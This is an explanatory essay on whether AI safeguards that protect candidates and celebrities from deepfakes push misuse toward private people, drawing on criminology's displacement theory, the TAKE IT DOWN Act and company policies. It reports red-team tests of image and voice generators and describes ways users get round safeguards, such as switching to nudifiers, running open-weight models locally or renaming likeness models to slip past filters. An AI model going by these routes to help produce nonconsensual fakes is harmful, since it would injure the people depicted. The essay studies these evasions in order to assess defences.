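# Does Protecting Elections and Celebrities from AI Misuse Push It onto Other Victims?

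## Which people and events AI safeguards protect most

Synthetic media are pictures, video and sound that an AI system has generated or altered. When they misrepresent a real person or event, they are commonly called "deepfakes", a word that first appeared in 2017 for videos that put female celebrities' faces on pornographic actors' bodies. *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom, divides harmful deepfakes by purpose: some demean the person they show, some defraud the people who see or hear them, and some disinform a wide public. These purposes overlap. A sexual fake of a woman running for office may damage her reputation and well-being even if it fools nobody.

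AI companies, online platforms and lawmakers have built safeguards against this material that protect some people more than others. Presidents, candidates and film stars are on lists of protected people that a nurse or a schoolgirl cannot join, and the rules introduced before elections have no equivalent for quarrels between former partners. This raises the worry that someone who cannot fake a senator may fake a neighbour instead, or switch to a tool with no rules.

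### How people make a synthetic likeness

A hosted generator runs on a company's servers, so the company can intervene at several points between the user's request, which often includes a photograph, and the finished picture or video. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes how this works in ChatGPT. A language model reads the request and can refuse it before the image model starts. A monitoring model then checks the text and any uploaded photograph, and it checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested these safeguards together, using prompts meant to draw out forbidden pictures. Depending on the version of the model, a forbidden image got through on 0.52 or 1.04 percent of the sexual prompts and on 0.35 or 0.71 percent of the political ones. Those rates come from a fixed set of hostile prompts, so they don't measure how often forbidden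 images get through in everyday use. Voice-cloning services follow the same pattern, with a recording of someone's speech in place of the photograph.

A nudifier is an app, site or bot that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image or video. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks online abuse, counted 181 websites offering this in March 2026. Together they drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and some charged as little as a dollar a picture. Ding and Suresh (2025) point out in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that keyword blocking needs a written prompt, while a nudifier's only input is the photograph. Keyword blocking also depends on an operator who wants to prevent abuse. Pressure on nudifiers therefore has to come from outside, from search engines, app stores, payment firms,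 web hosts and courts.

An open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can pair it with a likeness model, a small add-on trained on a handful of pictures of one person, usually through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), that makes the image model reproduce that person's face or body. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, researchers have found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable likeness models of real people since late 2022. When users do all this on their own computers, the image model's maker never sees the request, and users can remove any filter that came with the download. Safeguards can still be applied on the websites where people trade likeness models, and later wherever the finished picture appears. Many nudifiers run on these same open models but have a simpler interface.

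### Person-based and act-based safeguards

Safeguards also differ in what triggers them. A person-based safeguard depends on who appears in the material. Examples are a list of candidates whose voices a service will not clone and a register of faces that a platform searches for. An act-based safeguard depends on what the user is trying to do, whoever the victim may be. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, adopted an act-based safeguard in January 2026, after users had flooded the social network X with sexualised edits of women's photographs. It limited "undressing" edits no matter who was pictured.

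The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs uses one safeguard for well-known people and another for everyone, according to its *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026). Its "No Go Voices" system compares each uploaded recording with the voices of public officials, political candidates, celebrities and "other widely recognized figures", and is meant to block a match. Its "Voice CAPTCHA" compares the uploaded recording with a live one of the user reading a script that the system has just generated. This second check should protect a stranger or an ex-wife as well as it protects a president, because the user cannot speak live in any of their voices.

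A safeguard that only blocks a list of names could shift misuse from senators to neighbours, because a blocked user can keep the same tool and pick a victim who is not on the list. If the tool bans digitally undressing anyone, switching victims doesn't help, and the user has to find another tool.

### Refusals by the model

Coverage tends to start with the most powerful people and expand from there, as ElevenLabs' list shows. The company began it before the 2024 elections with candidates for president or prime minister, "starting with those in the US and the UK". OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) describes a British nonprofit's attempt that spring to clone eight politicians' voices on six services. ElevenLabs blocked the American and British politicians but not the continental Europeans, who included the president of France. ElevenLabs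 later reported in *An update on our preparation for elections* that the system covered hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities. The company doesn't say how widely recognized a person must be to qualify, so a town council candidate can't tell whether she is covered. Private people are not covered and depend on the live-voice check.

Image generators' rules on depicting real people have changed less steadily. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT refused in 2024 to make images of real people, including politicians. With a new image model in 2025, the company let users depict public figures unless they opted out by filling out a form. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI wanted to maximise creative freedom while preventing real harm.

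That October the Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, asked six generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) gives the results:

- Grok produced all fifteen.
- Meta's generator turned down only the singer Taylor Swift.
- ChatGPT allowed about half.
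- Sora, OpenAI's video app, made no video of anyone who had not opted in by recording a "cameo" of themselves.

The protest scene was mild, so the test measured whether the tools would depict famous people, and we can infer little from it about sexual or fraudulent requests. It does show that safeguards never protected public figures uniformly. Sora's consent rule was the strictest of those compared, and it did not depend on whether a person was famous.

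At least one image service still refuses some requests because of who is pictured. *VisualErase* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image models, reports a test in which a hosted service was asked to make Swift's face unidentifiable in a photograph. The service rejected the request under its public-figure category, although the edit would have removed her likeness.

### Election policies

Some rules protect an event, such as an election. OpenAI announced in a 20 October 2026 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that requests for pictures of election interference, or for pictures that might discourage voting, now produce cartoon-like drawings instead of realistic scenes. It also forbids using its products for mass campaign messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. These rules are act-based, but the acts all concern voting, so the people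 who benefit are voters, candidates and election officials. A different rule would have to cover a fake that a pupil makes of a teacher.

Coverage also varies by company. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared the companies' published plans in June. Google's elections page covered search, advertising and YouTube but did not discuss guardrails on its image and video generators. Meta's statement had no information about safeguards for its own AI models. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its commitments from the previous cycle, and xAI had no clear election policy. The audit *T2I Content Moderation 2024* found that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, allowed almost every prompt about political figures until two weeks before the 2024 US election, when it suddenly became stricter.

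### Likeness detection

Platforms can also look for fakes after upload. YouTube's likeness detection scans new videos for enrolled people's faces and shows each person the possible matches, so that they can ask for removal. According to YouTube's help page, enrolment requires a government identity document and a short video of the face, and the system cannot identify anyone who has not signed up. In spring 2026 it matched only faces, though YouTube planned to add voices.

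YouTube opened its likeness detection tool in stages. Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) reported that YouTube was extending it to everyone in its Partner Program, which pays established video makers. In March 2026 YouTube added a pilot group of government officials, candidates and journalists. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) quotes a YouTube vice president who justified the choice by saying that the risks of impersonation are "particularly high for those in the civic space". In April YouTube added film stars and other entertainers, who do not need a YouTube channel, according to its *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). In May it opened the tool to all creators over 18.

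That leaves out children, as well as adults with neither a channel nor a talent agency. They can still file a privacy complaint, but they have to find the video first. Even for people who enrol, a video may not be removed, since YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* allows for parody and satire. The scan also covers only videos uploaded to YouTube, so it wouldn't find a picture in a school group chat.

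### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the President signed on 19 May 2025, combines platform takedown rules and criminal law in one US federal statute. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal summary for members of Congress, explains both parts.

The Act's criminal provisions took effect immediately. They make it an offence to knowingly publish online an intimate image of an identifiable person, whether the image is authentic or a "digital forgery", meaning one made or altered with AI or other technology. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed the content in a public or commercial setting, that the content is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. For a forgery of a minor, they must prove that the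 publisher intended to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse anyone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months if it depicts an adult and 30 months if it depicts a minor.

The other part gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. It applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry users' own content, and to any site that regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate images as part of its business. Email and broadband providers are exempt. Once the person in the image, or a representative, sends a valid written notice, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty. The FTC (2026) wrote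 to fifteen large companies before the deadline, including Meta, TikTok and X. Soon afterwards, it sent warnings to twelve nudifier sites, according to Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*.

It is unclear whether the removal section covers digital forgeries, because it mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service thought a court could read it either way, but the letters to nudifier sites suggest that the FTC thinks it does. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, adds that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" means.

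Both parts of the Act cover conduct regardless of who the victim is, so a waitress has the same rights under it as a film star, though the "public concern" element might leave a politician with slightly less protection. The Act punishes publication and threats, so a man who makes a fake nude of an adult colleague and keeps it to himself does not break it. The duty to remove an image starts only after the victim learns of it and reports it, which Ding and Suresh note many survivors are unwilling or unable to do.

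Early enforcement has covered both famous women and private individuals. In June 2026 federal authorities seized two sites that posted deepfakes of famous women. On one of them, CFake.com, French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). The article also describes an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April after sending deepfakes to at least six women and, in one case, to a victim's co-workers.

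Almost every state has its own criminal deepfake rules, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*. Minnesota went further and banned nudification technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block that law. Masnick (2026) argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that the ban is probably unconstitutional because it is so broad, however bad the apps are.

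### The question

The special protections for prominent people thus come mostly from AI tools and platforms, while the federal law on intimate images treats victims alike. Those protections have not kept prominent people safe. Ding and Suresh cite a count of 35,545 sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress. Weaker protection also does not prove that a private victim was targeted in place of someone prominent, since a boy who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph may never have wanted a picture of a senator. Determining whether closer protection of prominent people increases abuse of others requires comparing the abuse private people face now with the abuse they would have faced if companies and lawmakers had protected everyone equally closely.

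## What displacement and diffusion of benefits mean

Criminologists studied this problem decades before deepfakes existed. If the residents of one street fit better locks, burglars may go to the next street instead. *Defining Displacement*, part of a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, defines displacement as the relocation of crime to another place, time, target, offence or tactic "as a result of" a prevention effort. A rise in burglary on the next street is therefore displacement only if the new locks caused it.

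### A claim about cause

In synthetic media, displacement is misuse that occurs elsewhere or in another form because a safeguard blocked its first form. To test for it, researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the safeguard, from earlier trends or from similar places that had no safeguard.

Suppose a large platform starts blocking sexual fakes in March, and a smaller site that carried 100 new fakes in February carries 160 in April. If the smaller site was already growing and would have carried 150 in April anyway, displacement accounts for only ten of the 60 extra fakes. If the safeguard also prevented 40 fakes on the large platform, its net effect is a reduction of 30.

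Criminologists disagree about how much the offender's reasons matter. Hesseling, in *Displacement* (1994), quotes the criminologist Thomas Gabor's definition, which requires the change in behaviour to be "designed to circumvent" preventive measures or other unfavourable conditions. By this definition, a burglar who passes a locked house and later robs a shop because it looked more profitable has not been displaced. Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* (1995), points out that police agencies usually care about the total number of robberies, whatever each robber's reasons. A counterfactual, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the measure, suits that purpose. By comparing groups, a researcher can show that a safeguard added about ten fakes without knowing which ten.

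### The six kinds of displacement

Thomas Reppetto listed five kinds of displacement in 1976, and Barr and Pease added perpetrator displacement in 1990. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | What changes | Burglary | Synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The place | Police patrol one estate, so a burglar works on the next one. | A platform removes sexual fakes, so the uploader posts them on another platform. |
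| Temporal | The time | Police patrol at night, so a burglar breaks in during the afternoon. | A company restricts pictures of candidates during a campaign, so a user waits until the restriction ends. |
| Tactical | The tool or method | Residents fit stronger door locks, so a burglar breaks a window. | A chatbot refuses to undress a woman in a photograph, so the user takes the same photograph to a nudifier. |
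| Target | The victim | One family installs an alarm, so a burglar chooses the house next door. | A voice-cloning service blocks a senator's voice, so the user clones a neighbour's. |
| Offence | The type of crime | A burglar gives up on houses and starts shoplifting. | A man who can't make a sexual fake of his former partner sends her threats instead. |
| Perpetrator | The offender | Police arrest a burglar, and someone else takes over the area. | The authorities seize a nudifier site, and another operator opens one for its customers. |

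The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls the arrival of new offenders "replacement" and reserves "displacement" for offenders who change what they do, so it does not count perpetrator displacement as displacement. Both can happen at once with nudifiers. If one site closes and a new operator opens another, the new operator has replaced the old one, and a customer who moves to the new site has been displaced.

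The difference between a place and a tool is also less clear online than on a housing estate, because a website can be both. It helps to separate making a fake from publishing it. A user who switches generators has changed tools, which is tactical displacement. If he then posts the picture on a different platform than before, that is spatial displacement. Both can happen together offline too. In *Anticipated Consequences*, Hamilton-Smith describes how street lights may drive an offender into a new area, where he also adapts his method to suit it.

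Displaced offenders don't always succeed. After 1,300 London post offices installed screens between cashiers and customers, robbers switched to other methods, mostly threatening staff with a firearm through the screen. Hesseling reports that robberies fell sharply while failed attempts rose. Similarly, someone blocked from making a fake with a good image generator may switch to a worse tool and produce a picture that convinces nobody. A count of attempts would then show more displacement than a count of usable fakes.

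When companies protect senators and film stars but not their neighbours, the concern is target displacement. The closest parallel in Hesseling's review is a British rule that required steering column locks on all new cars made in or imported to England from January 1971. The proportion of new cars stolen fell to about a third of its earlier level, but the risk to older cars without the locks almost doubled. Mayhew and colleagues, who studied the change in 1980, concluded that displacement to the older cars had offset the benefit. The parallel is limited, because a thief who wanted a car to drive could take an older one, whereas someone who wants to discredit a particular senator gains nothing by creating fake content about the senator's neighbour.

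### Diffusion of benefits

Misuse may also fall where nobody applied a safeguard. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), Clarke and Weisburd used the term "diffusion of benefits" for the spread of a measure's good effects beyond the places, people, crimes or periods it targets. Earlier researchers had noticed such effects and called them "halo" or "free rider" effects, but Clarke and Weisburd thought worry about displacement had kept criminologists from studying them properly. A 2011 review of policing research, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, found that diffusion appeared more likely than displacement.

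Clarke and Weisburd describe two mechanisms. The first is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how far the risk of being caught extends. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more. It took one of the camera buses round local schools, and several vandals were caught with much publicity. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because children didn't know which buses had cameras. The University of Surrey had a similar result after installing cameras that covered three of its four car parks. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, thefts and vandalism fell from 138 in the year before to 65 in the year after, and they fell just as much in the car park that the cameras didn't cover.

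Discouragement occurs when offenders decide that a crime is no longer worth the effort, even if they are no more likely to be caught. On one British housing estate, burglars had often broken into homes to empty coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The meters were replaced only in homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell across the estate. Clarke and Weisburd argue that burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of coins in any given home.

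Both mechanisms could apply to synthetic media. Deterrence would occur if a man who has heard of YouTube's likeness detection, but doesn't know who has enrolled, decided not to upload a fake of his former girlfriend. Discouragement would occur if a user tried to fake a famous singer, got refusals from several tools and lost interest before learning a method that would work on anyone.

Deterrence of this sort depends on offenders not knowing who has protection. When telephone companies in parts of New Jersey introduced Caller-ID, which shows the number of an incoming call, only 1 or 2 percent of customers had the device. Annoying calls still fell by about 20 percent, because a caller usually couldn't tell who had it. Car owners who buy a hidden tracking device, however, tend to advertise it on the car. Clarke and Weisburd regret this because it helps thieves pick out the cars without one.

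Users may discover the limits of AI tools just as easily. Someone who uploads a neighbour's voice finds out within seconds, and with little effort, whether the service will clone it. If he had overestimated the safeguard's reach, that belief may not last. Clarke and Weisburd accept that such bluffs can wear off, but they consider even a temporary reduction in crime worth having.

They also suggest concentrating protection on the most visible or attractive targets, so that offenders assume other targets are protected too. Protecting banks, for instance, might prevent more robberies elsewhere than protecting convenience stores would. If that holds for deepfakes, guarding celebrities could make private people safer. If offenders are displaced instead, the same measure would put private people at greater risk. The outcome depends largely on whether would-be fakers think the protection stops at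 celebrities.

Displacement and diffusion can happen together. In the invented example of the two sites, fifteen fakes could have moved from the large platform to the smaller one, while the smaller site's own users made five fewer because they had heard about the block. A researcher who has only the total sees an increase of ten and can't separate the two effects.

### What else can look like displacement

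If fakes of private people become more common after companies tighten protection for famous ones, displacement is one possible explanation, but at least four others would also fit.

A rise in abuse of other victims may be part of a general increase rather than displacement. Hesseling warns that crime near a protected area can rise because of a change in the number of offenders, new opportunities or the general trend, and that few researchers had allowed for this. After an anti-crime campaign in St Louis, household burglary rose for a time in the surrounding areas. Stenzel, who evaluated the campaign, suspected that new houses and shopping centres had raised crime there more than displacement had. Similarly, nudifiers that become cheaper and easier to use would produce more fakes of private people even if no company had protected celebrities. A general increase is the more likely explanation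 if the rise began before the safeguard, or if it is just as steep where the safeguard doesn't apply.

Better detection or reporting can raise the number of recorded cases even if the amount of abuse stays the same. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal process and YouTube's likeness detection gave people new ways to report or find fakes, including ones made long before. Researchers can guard against this by sorting fakes by creation date instead of report date. They can also ask a new sample of people the same questions every year, since the answers don't depend on whether a victim went to the police or a platform.

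Apparent displacement sometimes reflects only a change in labels. Gabor, in *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (1981), separates changes in offenders' behaviour from the effects of adjustments within criminal justice systems. Research on deepfakes needs the same distinction. If a platform moves fakes of minor online personalities from its "public figure" category to its "private person" category, the number of private victims appears to jump even though uploaders are doing nothing different. By contrast, an uploader who gives a likeness model of a singer a vague name to get past a filter has changed his method, which is tactical displacement.

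Researchers may also have changed where they look. Those who count victims on a site devoted to celebrity fakes will find mostly famous women, while those who survey school pupils will find mostly the pupils' classmates. Comparing a 2019 celebrity count with a 2026 school survey would therefore suggest a shift from famous victims to private ones, even if nobody making fakes had changed targets.

*The global crime drop and changes in the distribution of victimisation* (Pease and Ignatans, 2016) used an international crime survey in which twenty-five countries had taken part, but only thirteen more than once. The paper therefore compared countries with themselves over time, so that a change in the mix of countries wouldn't be mistaken for a trend. A study of deepfakes could do the same by following a fixed set of sites, as long as it also looked for new ones.

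Displacement can happen even when no other crime measurably increases. Clarke and Weisburd quote Pease on burglars who give up burglary, some for robbery, others for cheque fraud or drug dealing. Even if they all kept offending, the increase in each crime would be too small to distinguish from its normal variation. People who make AI fakes could be just as hard to detect if they disperse among private chats, small forums and software on their own computers.

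### Two hard cases

Finding the same person on a second platform after the first starts blocking sexual fakes proves little about displacement unless the researcher knows how much he posted there before and how that was changing. Suppose a man posts twenty fakes a month on the first platform and ten on the second, and the first begins to block them. A researcher who then finds him active on the second may be wrong to count him as displaced. If he still posts ten a month there, none of his posting has moved, and there are twenty fewer fakes a month. If he now posts sixteen and would otherwise have stayed at ten, six fakes are displaced. If he would have posted fourteen anyway because the second platform had attracted a larger audience, only two are displaced.

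The researcher also has to decide how long to track an offender after he is blocked. According to Barnes, a 1984 study by Bennett and Wright counted a burglar as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day as the one he had been prevented from committing. At the other extreme, some writers would count any crime he ever committed afterwards. For an uploader, a day is probably too short, because he may need a week to find a new site. But a fake he posts three years later, after a quarrel with someone he hadn't met at the time of the block, hardly replaces the ones that were blocked.

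In the other case, a pupil who has never tried to make a fake of anyone famous uses a cheap nudifier on a photograph of a classmate. Protection for celebrities did not block anything he wanted to do, so this is not target displacement, even if the number of such pupils rises in the same year that companies tighten their rules on celebrities.

Suppose instead that the pupil turned to the nudifier after a chatbot refused his request. That is tactical displacement. The chatbot probably refused because of a ban on undressing anyone, and without that ban his victim would still have been the classmate. Or he may have skipped the chatbot because friends told him that it refuses such requests. Some criminologists would not call that displacement, since nobody stopped him in person. Barnes disagrees, because a burglar who hears of an arrest and chooses another neighbourhood seems to him displaced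 "in every sense of the term". His view is better here too, because the chatbot's refusals to others still affected what the pupil did.

Celebrity protection could also have harmed the classmate more indirectly. People who wanted fakes of celebrities might have moved to nudifiers after other tools refused them, and their money might have let the operators cut prices until the pupil could afford to use one. In that case, he would not have made the picture without the protection. This would not fit the definition of displacement, because no safeguard blocked an earlier form of his own misuse. Anyone judging the protection should still count the harm against it, as an effect on the market for nudifiers. Showing that this happened would take evidence about who the nudifiers' customers are, where they came from and how their arrival affected prices.

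### Benign and malign displacement

Barr and Pease argued that displacement can leave people better off. They called it benign when the new pattern of crime does less harm than the old one and malign when it does more. Hamilton-Smith gives an example from Burnley, in the north of England, where criminal damage increased during a project to prevent burglary. He thought part of the increase came from burglars who had tried and failed to break into better-protected homes. If so, that displacement was benign, since most people would prefer a damaged door to a burglary.

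According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement can be benign if the new crimes are fewer or less serious, are spread across a larger pool of people instead of a few repeat victims, or move away from vulnerable groups such as children. Displacement in the opposite direction is malign. For example, displacement is benign if a user who can't make a realistic sexual video of an actress settles for an obvious cartoon of her, but malign if he makes an equally realistic video of a schoolgirl instead.

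These tests can conflict when abuse moves from prominent people to private ones. Some famous women appear in a huge number of fakes, so moving a thousand fakes from one singer to a thousand other women would spread the burden over more people, which counts as benign, but also shift it to people less able to get the pictures removed, which counts as malign. Counting the fakes won't settle which effect matters more, because a singer who already appears in thousands may hardly notice another, while a teacher can lose her job over a single one.

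Displacement can also teach offenders new methods. Barnes warns that offenders who need to make only small adjustments learn at their own pace and may commit more crime in the long run. A user who moves from a hosted generator to an open-weight model on his own computer has learned a method that no company can block, and he can use it against anyone. Barnes also thinks a large and unfamiliar enough change may persuade offenders to stop. Whether installing an open-weight model is still a large change depends on how much easier the available interfaces have made it.

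### Who bears the abuse that remains

If prevention can move crime from one person to another, then people who decide what to protect also help decide who becomes a victim. This was Barr and Pease's wider point. They saw no reason to treat the existing pattern of crime as fair, and Barnes reports that they thought displacement from high-crime neighbourhoods to safer ones could make the burden more equal. In *Distributive Justice and Crime*, Pease (2001) treated the risk of crime as a matter of distributive justice, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens. In *Distributive Justice and the Crime Drop*, Ignatans and Pease (2015) wrote, "Harms as well as goods should be distributed equitably." An AI company that draws up a list of protected voices is distributing a harm in this sense, even if it thinks only about the people on the list.

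A safeguard can reduce total abuse while a larger share of what remains falls on people with fewer means of redress. Whether a company or legislature may accept that depends on whether those people suffer more abuse than they would have without the safeguard. For example, without a safeguard there might be 100 fakes, 50 of prominent people and 50 of private people. If the safeguard leaves ten of prominent people and 40 of private people, the private share rises from half to four-fifths, but private people are better off. If it leaves ten of prominent people and 60 of private people, the total still falls to 70, but ten of those fakes are of private people who would otherwise have escaped.

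Ordinary crime has followed the first of these patterns. In Pease and Ignatans's survey data, the most victimised 1 percent of households suffered 30 percent fewer property crimes in 2000 than in 1992. Property crime fell even faster for everyone else, so the most victimised group's share of it rose by 43 percent, to nearly half. Pease and Ignatans compare a decline that mainly benefits people who suffer little crime to a regressive tax. They have good reason to want more help for the most victimised households, but the decline elsewhere did not require anyone in that group to suffer more crime.

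The other pattern is harder to defend. Its defenders can say that 30 fewer fakes spare up to 30 people, and that famous people have no weaker a claim to protection than anyone else. If companies protected nobody until they could protect everybody, there would be more victims. A fake of a candidate may also mislead voters, so counting only the people depicted leaves out some of the harm that protection prevents.

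Economists have usually been sceptical of measures that only shift crime. If a car owner fits an anti-theft device and the thief takes the next car, the owner has spent money without reducing the number of thefts. Mikos (2006) counters in *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* that the same crime hurts some victims much more than others. People who would suffer most have the strongest reason to pay for protection, so their precautions tend to shift crime towards people it hurts less. This can reduce total harm even when the number of crimes does not fall.

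That reasoning gives little support to protection based on fame. AI companies choose whom to put on their lists by prominence, and a pupil who would suffer more than a senator can't buy a place. The harm also depends on how quickly a victim can get a fake removed, because one that stays online for a year usually does more damage than one that a lawyer gets taken down within a day. If private victims suffer more from each fake, total harm might not fall even if the number of fakes drops from 100 to 70.

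The people who bear any abuse displaced by these protections had no say in them. Responsibility may not rest only with the faker, because the company is harder to excuse than a homeowner who locks her door and whose neighbour is robbed instead. The homeowner has only her own house to protect, but the company sets the rules for everyone who uses its tool and can know in advance whom those rules leave out. Legislators have even less of an excuse, since they owe protection to every citizen.

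If a company can protect only a few people or nobody, the lower total is a strong reason to protect the few. But it often has another choice, such as refusing to undress anyone in a photograph, and then the lower total is a poor reason to leave private people out. Some protections are hard to extend to everyone. A universal face register would require millions of people to hand over identity documents and videos of their faces, and many would reasonably refuse. A company that keeps such a register only for prominent people has a better case if it also makes it quick and easy for everyone else to get a fake removed.

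## Why misuse would move, premise by premise

The argument that guarding prominent people exposes everyone else depends on five premises about a person whom a safeguard has blocked:

1. He still wants what he wanted before.
2. Another victim, tool or place would give it to him.
3. Switching costs him less than the act is worth to him.
4. He knows of the alternative.
5. He was not already using the alternative as much as he cared to.

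If all five premises are true of a blocked user, he switches, and the new misuse is displacement. If any one is false, he stops or carries on with something he was already doing. If each premise held for 80 percent of blocked users, independently of the others, only about a third would meet all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the premises tend to be true of the same people, because someone who badly wants a fake is also more likely to look for other tools, so the share could be anywhere from a third to 80 percent.

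### The motive survives the block

A refusal removes an opportunity for misuse but leaves the motive in place. Research on terrorism supports this premise best, because terrorist groups keep the same aims for years and can pursue them in several ways. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly data on international attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts the number of each type of attack from the earlier numbers of every type, to estimate how far each type departed from its usual course once a policy began.

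After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers hold hostages inside a building, increased. Bocchino, in *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama article about Enders's work, describes the switch from hijackings to kidnappings and other hostage takings as one for one. Fortifying embassies led in the long run to fewer barricade missions and more assassinations. Bocchino explains that attackers went after embassy staff outside the grounds instead.

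The pooled evidence is less certain. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates prevention programmes, summarises five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security led to about six fewer hijackings per unit of time and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined change was not statistically significant, so the studies cannot show whether total attacks rose, fell or stayed the same. Four of the five used data from the same two decades, so they amount to far fewer than five separate tests. The averages come from *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), a review that located over 20,000 studies of terrorism, only seven of which contained even moderately rigorous evaluations.

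Terrorist groups also have members, money and plans that they can redeploy, and most people who misuse an image generator probably don't. A teenager who asks a chatbot for a fake of a singer, just to see whether it will comply, may lose interest when it refuses. The appeal of some misuse also depends on the particular tool. The users who had Grok undress women on X got a picture and an audience in the same place, while software on their own computers would give them only the picture. The premise is therefore most plausible for people with a lasting political, financial or sexual aim, and least plausible for misuse that nobody would have thought of without an easy tool.

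### Another victim, tool or place will do

Someone with a lasting motive still needs a substitute crime, and crimes that look alike to an outsider may be poor substitutes for the offender. *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the opportunities, costs and benefits of a particular kind of crime. For thefts of cash, these include the likely haul, the skill and planning required, the need for accomplices, the chance of arrest and whether the thief has to face the victim. Pickpocketing and insurance fraud both bring in money, but a skilled pickpocket with no patience for paperwork can't easily switch to insurance fraud.

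Displacement is likely when the alternative shares the properties that matter to the offender. Hesseling adds that offenders switch most readily to targets they already know. For synthetic media, these properties include whose face or voice the fake uses, how convincing it has to be, who will see it, how much skill it takes and how easily someone could trace it. How much each property matters varies greatly between offenders.

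A fan who wants sexual pictures of one particular star cares most about her face, so a picture of his neighbour is no substitute, however easy it is to make. If a celebrity safeguard blocks him, he might look for a tool that will still depict the star, or settle for another actress whom the safeguard doesn't cover. He is unlikely to switch to pictures of a private woman.

A scammer cares less about whose face he uses than about whether his victims trust it. A famous investor, a family doctor or a grandson may all work. They aren't equally useful, because an advertisement with the investor can reach a million strangers, while the grandson's voice works on one family and requires a recording of him. Some scammers would rather use a minor celebrity who isn't on any list of protected people, or invent a financial adviser, which impersonates nobody but still takes money from the people who are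 fooled. Even so, a celebrity safeguard could plausibly lead a scammer to use a private person's face or voice instead.

A political operative has a fixed aim and several ways to pursue it, much like the groups Enders and Sandler studied. Protecting film stars affects him only if he was planning a fake endorsement. Protecting candidates affects him more, but targeting a random stranger instead wouldn't help him. He would need someone connected with the same contest, such as a candidate for a lower office, an election clerk or the protected candidate's daughter. Some misuse could therefore shift to private people, but only to a few of them. He could also keep his original target and change his method, for example by editing real footage misleadingly.

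Someone who wants to humiliate an acquaintance has usually chosen his victim before he chooses a tool. He makes the fake so that she, or people who know her, will see it. A rule that protects singers did not divert him to her, because a fake of a singer would not have served his purpose. The same is true of the pupil who used a nudifier on a classmate's photograph. Any count of private victims that combines such fakes with those made by scammers will overstate the displacement that celebrity safeguards could have caused.

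### Switching costs less than the act is worth

A substitute may exist and still not be worth the trouble. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, the draft of a study of car theft in Mexico, wrote the thief's decision as an inequality. He steals a car if

B × (1 − P) − J × P ≥ C

where B is what a buyer will pay him for it, P is the probability that he fails, J is the harm that jail would do him, and C is the cost of the theft in time and equipment. Anything that raises P or C makes the car less attractive.

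A simpler version with invented numbers shows how one safeguard can affect two people differently. Each option's score is its value to the offender minus effort and risk, and quitting scores zero. The offender chooses the option with the highest score. A fake made with a popular tool takes 1 point of effort and carries 1 point of risk, whoever it depicts. An unguarded tool takes 5 points of effort, because he has to find it and learn to use it, and carries 2 points of risk, because its operator might misuse his payment details. The popular tool then starts blocking fakes of celebrities.

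| Offender | Value of faking a star | Value of faking a private person | Star, popular tool (before the block) | Star, unguarded tool | Private person, popular tool | What he does after the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual fan | 6 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −1 | Gives up |
| Keen fan | 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 | −1 | Changes tool |
| Scammer | 10 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 5 | Changes victim |
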